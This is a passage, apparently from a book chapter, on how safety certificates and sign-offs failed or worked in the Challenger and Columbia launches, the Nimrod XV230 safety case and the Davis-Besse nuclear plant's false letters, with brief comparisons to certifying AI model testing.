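2. NASA project managers received the certificates. At the Marshall centre in Alabama, which oversaw the booster rockets, the contractors and managers also presented the results to the centre's director.
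3. The shuttle programme manager in Houston received endorsements that each part had been properly built, assembled and tested.
4. About two weeks before launch, a senior official from NASA headquarters chaired the flight readiness review for the whole mission.

A management team dealt with any new problems after that, and met one day before launch to settle whatever was still open.

For Challenger's flight, Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, signed his company's certificate on 9 January. On 15 January he signed an endorsement together with Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters. Neither document mentioned the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between the booster's segments. In 1982 NASA had classified the seals as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal eroded in 1985, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches,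 which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row.

The officials at the top two levels didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. Several inches of paperwork from the readiness reviews contained nothing about the problem. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission found that the records for this flight contradicted him.

### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might be about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had leaked more hot gas past the first seal than any other. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, had inspected its joints afterwards and found soot as black as coal. He feared that colder, stiffer rubber would seal the joints too slowly.

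On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly conceded that he couldn't quantify the danger. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster, like Lund, said he couldn't recommend launching.

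Thiokol's staff then left the call for a discussion that was supposed to last five minutes but took half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, though according to Boisjoly none of the engineers had spoken in favour. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night had found itself trying to prove that they would fail.

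At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at NASA, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, assumed he would have to sign the company's recommendation to launch Challenger and said he wouldn't. Kilminster, his immediate superior, signed it in Utah. McDonald kept arguing for a delay because of the cold seals, the ice on the launch pad, and the storm that was driving away the booster recovery ships. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. He then waited by the fax machine and brought them the signed page.

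McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident under oath, "I chose not to sign that," though people often remember this as a superior overruling an engineer. He thought the engineers who had the data should make the decision. He also said that a written approval wasn't normal at that stage, and that he had never said outright during the conference that he opposed the launch. Mulloy testified that he didn't know anyone had asked McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such documents. KPBS (2021) reports that McDonald later called his refusal the smartest decision of his life. The refusal was brave, but it didn't formally withdraw anything NASA needed, because someone else at the company was ready to sign.

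Kilminster's signature affected what senior officials were told. At about 5 a.m., William Lucas, the director of Marshall, asked what had happened and saw the fax. He had heard that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching, but he testified that he didn't tell the officials above him because Kilminster had signed the document. He also said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost unanimously against launching. The fax made the disagreement look settled because it gave the company's final answer and left out the argument.

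Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, had tried to refuse too. Its managers worried that ice from the launch tower could damage the heat tiles, and told NASA they couldn't assure it that a launch was safe. NASA's managers didn't take this as a "no". The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that a launch was unsafe. The ice didn't cause the accident, but the exchange shows how easily a customer can miss a refusal from a contractor that is reluctant to offend it.

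Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. Thiokol afterwards gave McDonald and Boisjoly new jobs. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, told Kilminster that the two should be "promoted, not demoted or pushed aside", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

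### Columbia and the crossed-out sentence

The flight readiness review failed in a similar way before NASA lost Columbia and its crew of seven in February 2003. In October 2002, insulating foam fell from another shuttle's fuel tank and dented a booster. The review for the next flight accepted that the tank was still safe to fly, and NASA let missions continue while engineers looked for the cause. They hadn't finished when Columbia took off in January. Foam hit its wing during launch, and the damage let in hot gas when the shuttle returned to Earth.

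The board that investigated the accident found the reasoning at the October review weak. Foam had come off so often without disaster that managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers didn't try to get them. The board observed that, as on the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, although managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe. It recommended that an independent engineering authority, funded from outside the shuttle programme, verify launch readiness.

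NASA's certificate had changed by June 2006, when the agency was preparing to launch Discovery. Bryan O'Connor, its head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, thought foam from one part of the fuel tank could destroy the shuttle. They signed the certificate but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" and wrote in their objections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated as an "unacceptable risk".

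The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Neither man opposed the decision, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could take shelter in the space station (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). O'Connor said he wasn't going to "lie down in the flame trench or throw down my badge" (*STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*). Griffin knew exactly which risk he was accepting and who disagreed with him. Discovery flew safely that July, though that doesn't prove he was right about the odds.

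NASA's rules now let staff agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. If someone dissents formally, both sides write down the facts and their reasons and take the dispute to the next level of management, and if necessary up to NASA's administrator. Engineering, safety and medical officials outside the project must formally agree before the project accepts a remaining safety risk, and the people who will face the danger must consent.

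These rules don't remove the pressure to fly. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures while carrying two astronauts to the space station, and they eventually came home in another company's spacecraft. In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, according to Scientific American. He classified the flight as the most serious type of mishap. ClickOrlando (2026) reports that he said NASA had not done so earlier because of internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule.

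Three weeks later, managers reviewed Artemis II, which was to carry four astronauts around the Moon, and agreed to proceed (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch*, 2026). They allowed some quiet time for anyone to object, and nobody did (KWBU, 2026). Reinartz had also asked for objections in 1986 and heard none, although several people on the call had them.

The silence at the Artemis review was probably more genuine, because NASA had spent months testing the capsule's heat shield after an earlier uncrewed flight damaged it. But National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that at least one prominent critic remained unconvinced before launch. The crew returned safely, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the heat shield had performed as expected.

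### What a refusal can stop

Thiokol had the power to stop the Challenger launch. Hardy said he wouldn't launch without the company's agreement, so a firm refusal from its managers would probably have been enough. McDonald didn't have that power, because NASA needed a signature from Thiokol but not his in particular. If the rules had required his, he would have faced the pressure that Lund and Kilminster did.

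| Who refuses | Immediate effect | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline inspector | The aircraft stays on the ground | Inspection managers, or the executive over both inspection and maintenance |
| FAA delegate at Boeing | The delegate's approval is missing | Another delegate or the FAA, if satisfied that the design complies |
| McDonald in 1986 | None | His immediate superior |
| O'Connor and Scolese in 2006 | The certificate shows their objection | NASA's administrator |

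A refusal that stops a launch is more powerful than one that is only recorded, but it also puts much more pressure on the person refusing. O'Connor and Scolese could be frank partly because they weren't deciding alone whether the shuttle flew.

The power to block works best for narrow questions that somebody can check. An airline inspector can usually show a sceptical manager the crack. Hallam's head of testing could hold back a model because the planned tests are incomplete or the report leaves out some of the results. Competent people will disagree on the broader question of whether the remaining danger is worth accepting. The 2006 certificate is a better precedent for that decision. The experts record their objections, and an identified person with authority over the launch answers them and decides.

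Under either arrangement, if one officer refuses to sign and another signs instead, the certificate should name the person who refused and give the reason. This would take a company almost no effort, and in Challenger's case it would have put McDonald's objection on the page that Lucas read at five in the morning.

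## Signing a safety case: the Nimrod aircraft

The manufacturer wrote most of the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, an independent adviser approved it, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after the ministry finished the safety case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

Eleven minutes after refuelling in mid-air, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had broken into the pressurised cabin, and the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The crew couldn't get to that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire extinguisher.

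The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after nearly two years' work. Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

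### How the fatal hazard got through

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost about £400,000 in total.

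BAE was supposed to find the aircraft's hazards, judge how serious each one was, and show what kept it under control. It handed over its work with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it only vaguely recommended further work. One was hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct, which later destroyed XV230.

Haddon-Cave found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how much work was still open. QinetiQ sent someone who was poorly briefed. Neither QinetiQ nor the ministry's team asked the obvious questions, and both signed off BAE's work. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

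The ministry's team then had to deal with the remaining hazards itself. It classified H73 as "Tolerable", a rating Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong. In November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, the same type of duct had ruptured in another Nimrod. He called the rupture a missed "wake up call".

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The assumption was understandable, but 30 years of successful flying is much weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the fire happens less than about once in 100,000 hours. Designers usually want a fault that destroys the aircraft to be far rarer than that.

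The calculation also assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same, but both had changed. The Nimrod's makers had fitted the original duct in about 1969, an additional cooling system in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave found a design flaw in each. The RAF began flying the fleet much harder in the late 1990s, when the aircraft were already old. Much of the reassuring record therefore came from years when the Nimrod had fewer of these flaws and did easier work.

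### Who had read what

| | Part in the safety case | What they had read | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases and presented them as complete | Its own reports, so it knew about the gaps | The Nimrod's long service |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | Signed off BAE's work and classified the leftover hazards | BAE's reports, but not carefully | BAE's account of its work, and an adviser who raised no alarm |
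| QinetiQ | Signed off BAE's work as independent adviser | None of BAE's reports | What BAE told it |
| Crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base | None | Very few knew the safety case existed | Everyone above |

Group Captain George Baber led the ministry's Nimrod team, and Wing Commander Michael Eagles was supposed to manage production of the safety case. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the review found that Eagles handed the work "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager without enough experience to run it. Walsh assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and didn't tell his superiors when he realised he had overlooked some. The review also found that Baber failed to take reasonable care in signing off the project.

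At QinetiQ, the task manager, Martyn Mahy, either signed off BAE's reports without reading them or approved of others doing so. Colin Blagrove, the technical assurance manager, was ultimately responsible for ensuring that QinetiQ didn't sign anything it shouldn't. QinetiQ's sign-off made things worse, because it let the ministry believe that someone competent had reviewed the reports. An outside check of this kind is the usual answer to worries about a company marking its own work.

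Baber told the inquest in 2008 that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe if it had known then what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. That is probably true, and it would have been a good defence to a charge of false certification under most of the American laws on company accounts. But BAE's own reports had left H73 open, so the team could have known at the time that nobody had finished assessing this duct.

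A certificate reading "No hazard remains open or unclassified, except those listed here" would have been more useful than one reading "the safety case is sound." The second might not have helped, since the people signing appear to have believed something like it. With the first, BAE's managers would have had to list the gaps or knowingly sign something false, and Baber could have checked it in an afternoon by counting the open and unclassified hazards. Hallam would likewise do better to certify the number of unfinished tests on her model than the general quality of the argument.

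### Safety cases as paperwork

Haddon-Cave thought the problems went well beyond the Nimrod, and he listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. He said consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices and to give the report what he called a "thud factor". The ministry routinely hired outsiders who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and repaired it had little or no say. Authors gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, without accounting for how they had aged, and the finished documents sat on shelves.

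The fault most relevant to a signatory is that people writing safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for what could make it unsafe. A team that has to conclude that an aircraft is safe will generally do so. Haddon-Cave had the same worry about the diagrams many engineers use, which put the claim that the system is safe at the top and break it down into smaller claims. He had seen some that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

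Auditors didn't catch this because they mostly checked that people had followed the process. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", writing them in-house, keeping them short, and giving front-line staff a major part in them. He also adopted a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, that the document should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This seems right for AI too, because the author has to name the risks and controls, and the signatory can then ask about them.

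He did not want to abolish safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly. The Nimrod example is therefore evidence against accepting a safety case nobody has read, rather than against writing one. Still, ordinary incentives produced the Nimrod's safety case. A thick report suited both BAE, which wanted to finish on time and win similar work on other aircraft, and the ministry's team, which wanted to announce the first safety case for an old aircraft.

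The ministry kept the term "safety case", and its current rules, such as the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1200*, refer to an "Air System Safety Case". However, the authority's manual on the subject, *MASSC*, now places responsibility on the operator, "who understands the system".

### Naming ten people

The review criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying he did so only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". He judged them by what was reasonable to expect of someone of their rank and role at the time. This is close to the reasonable steps test that British regulators applied to Carlos Abarca at TSB.

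Two of the ten had nothing to do with signing the safety case. General Sir Sam Cowan and then Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger had run the organisation that supported military equipment in service. In 2000 Cowan set a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, and Pledger kept to it while Britain was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Haddon-Cave blamed the cuts and constant reorganisation for weakening the whole airworthiness system. A former senior officer told him that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

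People objected to the naming on several grounds. The campaigning web page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that the failures went back to the mid-1980s, and that the review blamed the people in post from 1998 while praising their predecessors. It adds that those named had no right of reply. They had at least given evidence, because the review discusses and rejects one BAE engineer's claim that he was only keeping a "top level" eye on the project. But the review wasn't a trial, and they had no obvious way to appeal. The argument about dates is a reasonable defence of the two senior commanders, but a much weaker one for people who signed off reports in 2004 without reading them properly.

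BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, had a different complaint. Asked about the review, he said it had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009). Nineteen interviews are enough if they include the people who ran the project. The company had already accepted "full responsibility" for its failings and apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

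I think the hardest objection is one that comes out of the review itself.

The Nimrod review recommended a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of unfair blame, but its account of mistakes by Walsh, a junior civilian, led to coverage in the national newspapers. The review accepted that Walsh should never have been in that position. It called his failure to own up his most serious failing, so the intended lesson was that people should speak up early. A safety manager reading the coverage might also have concluded that it was better not to take the job.

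The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told Parliament that the RAF had moved the two criticised officers who were still serving to posts with no responsibility for safety (Hansard, *Nimrod Review*, 2009). QinetiQ suspended the two employees who had been criticised on full pay and commissioned its own inquiry (*Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*). News that QinetiQ's chief executive was leaving emerged within hours of the report, but the company denied any connection (Physics Today, *QinetiQ chief resigns*, 2009).

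Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* reports that some of the families considered pressing for corporate manslaughter charges against BAE and QinetiQ. The modern offence took effect only in 2008, after the crash. Under the older law, prosecutors had to show that someone at the very top of the company was personally guilty, which would have been difficult because most of those criticised were managers further down.

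### Duty holders

Ainsworth also told MPs that the head of the RAF and the ministry's chief airworthiness engineer had assured him that its aircraft were safe to fly. Frank Cook, a Labour MP, asked whether he would have received the same assurance on the day XV230 was lost. Ainsworth replied that Haddon-Cave had also given him this assurance on the morning of the exchange. This was a reasonable answer, because Haddon-Cave was independent and had promised to raise the alarm early if he found the fleet unsafe. But Cook was right to question the original assurance, which would have rested on the safety case.

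The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, a statement Haddon-Cave issued in December 2009. In April 2010, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, an internal regulator separate from the people who buy and fly aircraft. It also made named commanders "duty holders", personally answerable for the risk that flying under their command kills someone.

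There are three levels of duty holder. The first is usually the commander of an air station, the second is the senior officer in charge of a group of stations or aircraft types, and the third is the head of the service. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020* describes them as "legally accountable individuals". Under its *RA 1210*, they answer personally to the Defence Secretary through the duty holders above them. Prosecutors can't charge the Crown under British health and safety law, but they can charge individuals who work for it.

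A duty holder must judge whether each risk to life is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If a risk fails either test and he can't correct that, he must refer it to the duty holder above him or stop the flying. The duty lasts as long as he holds the post, as it does for a British bank manager.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The ALARP test comes from a 1949 case about a coal miner killed by falling rock. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

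Take an invented fleet with ten years of service left. Engineers estimate that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fire destroying one of the aircraft and its crew of 14. An extinguisher would reduce that to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of lives saved is

14 × (0.01 − 0.001) × 10 = 1.26.

If the duty holder values each life at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use for road safety, the extinguisher is worth about £2.5 million, ignoring the value of the aircraft. He must fit it if it costs £1.5 million. If it costs £10 million, four times the benefit, he would have to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. At £50 million he could easily justify refusing.

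If the fleet is due to retire in two years, the same extinguisher saves 0.25 lives and is worth £0.5 million, so even the £1.5 million version becomes arguable. The ministry kept postponing the Nimrod's retirement, so a commander who did this sum honestly each time could turn down the same repair for a decade, although it would have been clearly worthwhile at the start.

After the inquest, the coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until the RAF had completed certain repairs. Haddon-Cave wrote that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP. The ALARP test counts time and trouble as well as money, so it doesn't automatically forbid flying until every worthwhile repair is complete. If the remaining risk is tolerable, a commander may have good reason to keep flying under restrictions while mechanics repair the fleet.

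ALARP is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk, because it would require a developer to add any cheap safeguard it had left out, even if the model were very useful. But deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost requires an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Hallam's experts may disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand, so the calculation could justify almost any safeguard or none, depending on whose estimate is used.

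### How the system has worked

The MAA External Audit Panel audited the new authority in 2012, 2014 and 2017. In 2012 it found that duty holders understood risk to life, but that the ministry still had to clarify how responsibility was divided between them and the organisations that support them. That division matters because a station commander doesn't control the budget for modifying his aircraft.

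The 2014 panel judged the authority effective. Three years later, the MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reported that the people the authority regulates thought the duty holder model "added real value". This evidence is about as weak as the British banks' praise for their own regime, because many of the panel's interviewees were duty holders and the authority's director had commissioned the audit.

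Some of the panel's interviewees thought commanders had come to depend on the regulator as a "goalkeeper" to catch whatever they missed. The regulator received about 13,000 safety reports a year and didn't have enough staff to analyse them. Military staff often moved on after 15 months to two years. The panel wanted the regulator to encourage a culture of achieving safety rather than "serving the processes themselves", which suggests that paper safety persisted after it had been exposed. The panel also suggested that the regulator consider checking the most senior duty holders.

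Commanders have been willing to ground aircraft. In April 2014 the RAF grounded its nearly 150 air cadet gliders because it couldn't show that they were airworthy, and many never flew again. In November 2016 it grounded all six of its Sentry surveillance aircraft after a routine inspection found problems with the wiring. Aerossurance cites reports that wires had been arcing under the floor and that the fire blankets weren't fireproof. The Nimrod had also been an old aircraft with a hidden fire hazard, but the RAF grounded the Sentry before anyone died. Yet some months later, the MAA External Audit Panel found that the authority's main database still showed no problem with the Sentry.

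Aircraft needed in a war are harder to ground than gliders for teenagers. In July 2012 two Tornado jets collided over the Moray Firth in Scotland, killing three of the four airmen. The military inquiry listed the lack of a collision warning system among the contributory factors. The ministry had been considering one for the Tornado since the 1990s. A station commander couldn't buy the system himself, and grounding every Tornado until it arrived would have taken the RAF's main strike aircraft out of Afghanistan. He could refer the risk to his superiors, but this reduces the risk only if someone senior pays for a fix.

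A duty holder can also lack information about a risk. In November 2011 Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, a pilot in the Red Arrows display team, died when his ejection seat fired on the ground and his parachute failed to open because a bolt was too tight. The manufacturer, Martin-Baker, had warned some foreign air forces about this danger but not the RAF, so Cunningham's commanders could not have considered whether to loosen the bolt. Martin-Baker pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, and in 2018 a judge fined it £1.1 million.

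## Sworn statements and checked evidence: nuclear power, weapons and submarines

An American nuclear operator that learned of a danger like Martin-Baker's bolt would have to tell its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), within two working days. One of the operator's officers must sign any application for a new or amended licence under oath or affirmation, and the NRC can demand sworn answers to safety questions at other times. SB 1047's perjury clause would have put AI developers in a similar position.

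### The oath and the rules behind it

The main purpose of the oath is to "heighten the signer's awareness of the legal obligation to tell the truth", according to NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* (2001). A senior officer such as the site's vice-president usually signs, but the company can authorise someone else in writing. Instead of swearing before a notary, the officer may declare "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct", using exactly the prescribed wording. The guidance doesn't specify what the officer should read or check before signing.

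Two other rules matter more. The first, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires whatever an operator gives the regulator to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule has no test of what anyone knew, so the company can break it by an honest mistake.

A narrower federal rule covers individuals, according to eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*. Employees and contractors may not submit information that they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. The rule applies whether or not they signed anything, and it covers lies to the operator as well as to the regulator. The NRC can ban offenders from the industry. If AI had such a rule, Hallam's head of testing would risk his career by deceiving her on an internal form. The same ban appears in Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, according to eCFR.

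The NRC has occasionally required answers from chief executives. In October 1996, it asked every reactor operator how accurate its plant's design records were and required chief executives to respond under oath, according to Greenpeace's *request for enforcement action*. The petition alleges that FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, never finished the checks it had promised in response.

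### What Davis-Besse told the regulator

At Davis-Besse, 69 nozzles carry the control rods through the domed steel lid of the reactor. The water inside is at about 2,000 pounds per square inch and contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. In early 2001 a plant of similar design in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A crack like that can grow until the nozzle shoots out of the lid and the coolant escapes.

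On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked operators what inspections they had done. High-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, had to inspect every nozzle by 31 December or justify running longer. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown the following spring, because stopping early would waste fuel and require buying expensive replacement power.

It made its case in five letters. An appeals court later described how staff prepared the first one, in an opinion that the NRC (2010) filed in a related case:

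1. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had inspected and cleaned the lid in 2000, wrote that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles that year.
2. Prasoon Goyal, who had led the 1996 inspection, questioned the figure because boric acid deposits had blocked the view. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority" of the nozzles, and then to 90% when a colleague asked what "majority" meant. Goyal objected again.
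3. Rodney Cook, a contractor, put the letter together.
4. The reviewers signed an internal cover page called a green sheet. Goyal thought the letter made the inspections sound more thorough than they were, but he signed. David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, signed for himself and for his boss, Steve Moffitt.
5. The company sent the letter to the NRC on 4 September, under the requirement for a sworn response.

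Guy Campbell, FirstEnergy's vice-president at the plant, was the officer due to swear to it. Cook (2001), in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, circulated a draft with an affirmation in Campbell's name that its contents were true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The draft still contained Goyal's comments, including "not a correct statement" beside one description of the 1998 inspection. The NRC had issued its guidance on oaths the day before. A draft of a later letter, FirstEnergy's *Supplemental Information in Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01*, also included an affirmation prepared for Campbell.

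The company had a duty to be accurate even if it didn't know a statement was wrong, but the oath drafted for its officer excused ignorance, as Hallam's "to my knowledge" certificate did. The people who knew what was wrong with the letter were two or three levels below Campbell, and the green sheet showed their signatures but left out their argument about percentages.

The NRC wasn't satisfied, and on 28 September one of its officials phoned Campbell and suggested shutting down before the end of the year. Geisen remembered Campbell being angry about the call, according to *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (Clark, Ghasemian and Sexton, 2009), which sets out the case the regulator's lawyers later made against Geisen. Senior managers then became much more involved.

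On 3 October Geisen told the NRC that staff had inspected 100% of the lid, although deposits had prevented a firm conclusion about five or six nozzles. A week later he and his colleagues wrote slides for a briefing the next day. On one slide they claimed that video recordings had "verified" every nozzle to be free of the telltale deposits, but Siemaszko hadn't yet finished going through the recordings nozzle by nozzle.

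The company sent his table of results to the NRC on 17 October. An NRC inspector later went through the same videotapes and counted far fewer nozzles:

| Inspection | Nozzles viewed, according to the company | Nozzles visible on the tapes | Nozzles visible well enough for a proper check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because the company's safety argument depended on it. FirstEnergy reasoned that if every nozzle was sound when the plant restarted in May 1996, no crack could have started before then, and even the worst possible crack would take seven and a half years to grow past the safe limit. That gave the plant until November 2003. The arithmetic is correct, but if a crack had started unseen in the spring of 1994, the same calculation would have given a deadline in the autumn of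 2001, when the company was writing the letters. Campbell could have asked how anyone knew that the nozzles were sound in 1996 without being an expert on metal fatigue.

On 8 November Geisen played parts of the inspection videos to NRC staff. Allen Hiser, one of the staff present, testified that Geisen showed none of the 2000 tape and said it was "even worse" than the one they were watching. Despite this fairly strong hint, in early December the NRC accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

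Between 6 and 10 March, FirstEnergy told the NRC about the cavity (NRC, 2002). Workers had found it by chance when a cracked nozzle moved. Acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, less than four-tenths of an inch thick, to hold back the coolant. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years. A later review criticised the NRC for failing to put together information it already had, EHS Today reports, although two of its inspectors were based at the plant.

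### Who paid for the false letters

| | Part in the letters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's nuclear company | Submitted them | $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and a separate $5.45 million fine |
| Guy Campbell | Named in drafts as the officer who would swear to them | Not indicted |
| Steve Moffitt | Geisen signed the first green sheet for him | The NRC ordered a five-year ban |
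| David Geisen | Approved all five and briefed the NRC | Convicted on three of five counts; home confinement and probation |
| Andrew Siemaszko | Drafted the claims about inspections | Fired, banned for five years and convicted |
| Prasoon Goyal | Objected, then signed | Fired and banned for one year; prosecution deferred |
| Rodney Cook | Assembled the first letter | Acquitted |

In its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department (2006), FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. The $28 million it agreed to pay reflected the revenue it had gained by delaying the inspection (Justice Department, *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). Basing the penalty on the gain is sensible, but a company that expects to be caught only half the time could still expect to profit.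 The NRC's own fine was the largest it had ever imposed (NRC, 2006).

Prosecutors charged the three men, who had all handled the evidence, under a general law against lying to the government, which doesn't require an oath. Campbell may well have believed the letters, so it isn't a scandal that he escaped prosecution, but it shows how little the sworn signature counted once the case reached court. He had also left the plant by the time anyone found the cavity. FirstEnergy had announced in November 2001 that he would move to its Perry plant on 24 December, according to NRC's *First Energy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC) announces Management Changes* (2001).

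Geisen admitted that the statements were false but testified that he hadn't known it at the time. As at Bernard Ebbers's trial, the jurors could treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but they couldn't convict Geisen for carelessness. They took more than three days to reach a verdict, and the judge called it "a close case". Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

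The NRC had also banned him from the industry for five years. A board of its administrative judges heard much of the same evidence as the jury and set the ban aside in 2009. The jury found beyond reasonable doubt that he had known, but the board's majority wasn't persuaded, even on a lower standard of proof. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) records that the NRC's commissioners upheld the board's decision in August 2010, six weeks after the appeals court upheld his conviction.

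Geisen's signature on the green sheets didn't settle the question, even though signing at least one of them made him responsible for verifying the letter's technical accuracy. Clark and colleagues noted that a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate has the same limit. If the green sheet had required Geisen to state which tapes he had watched, and on what date, there would have been much less to argue about.

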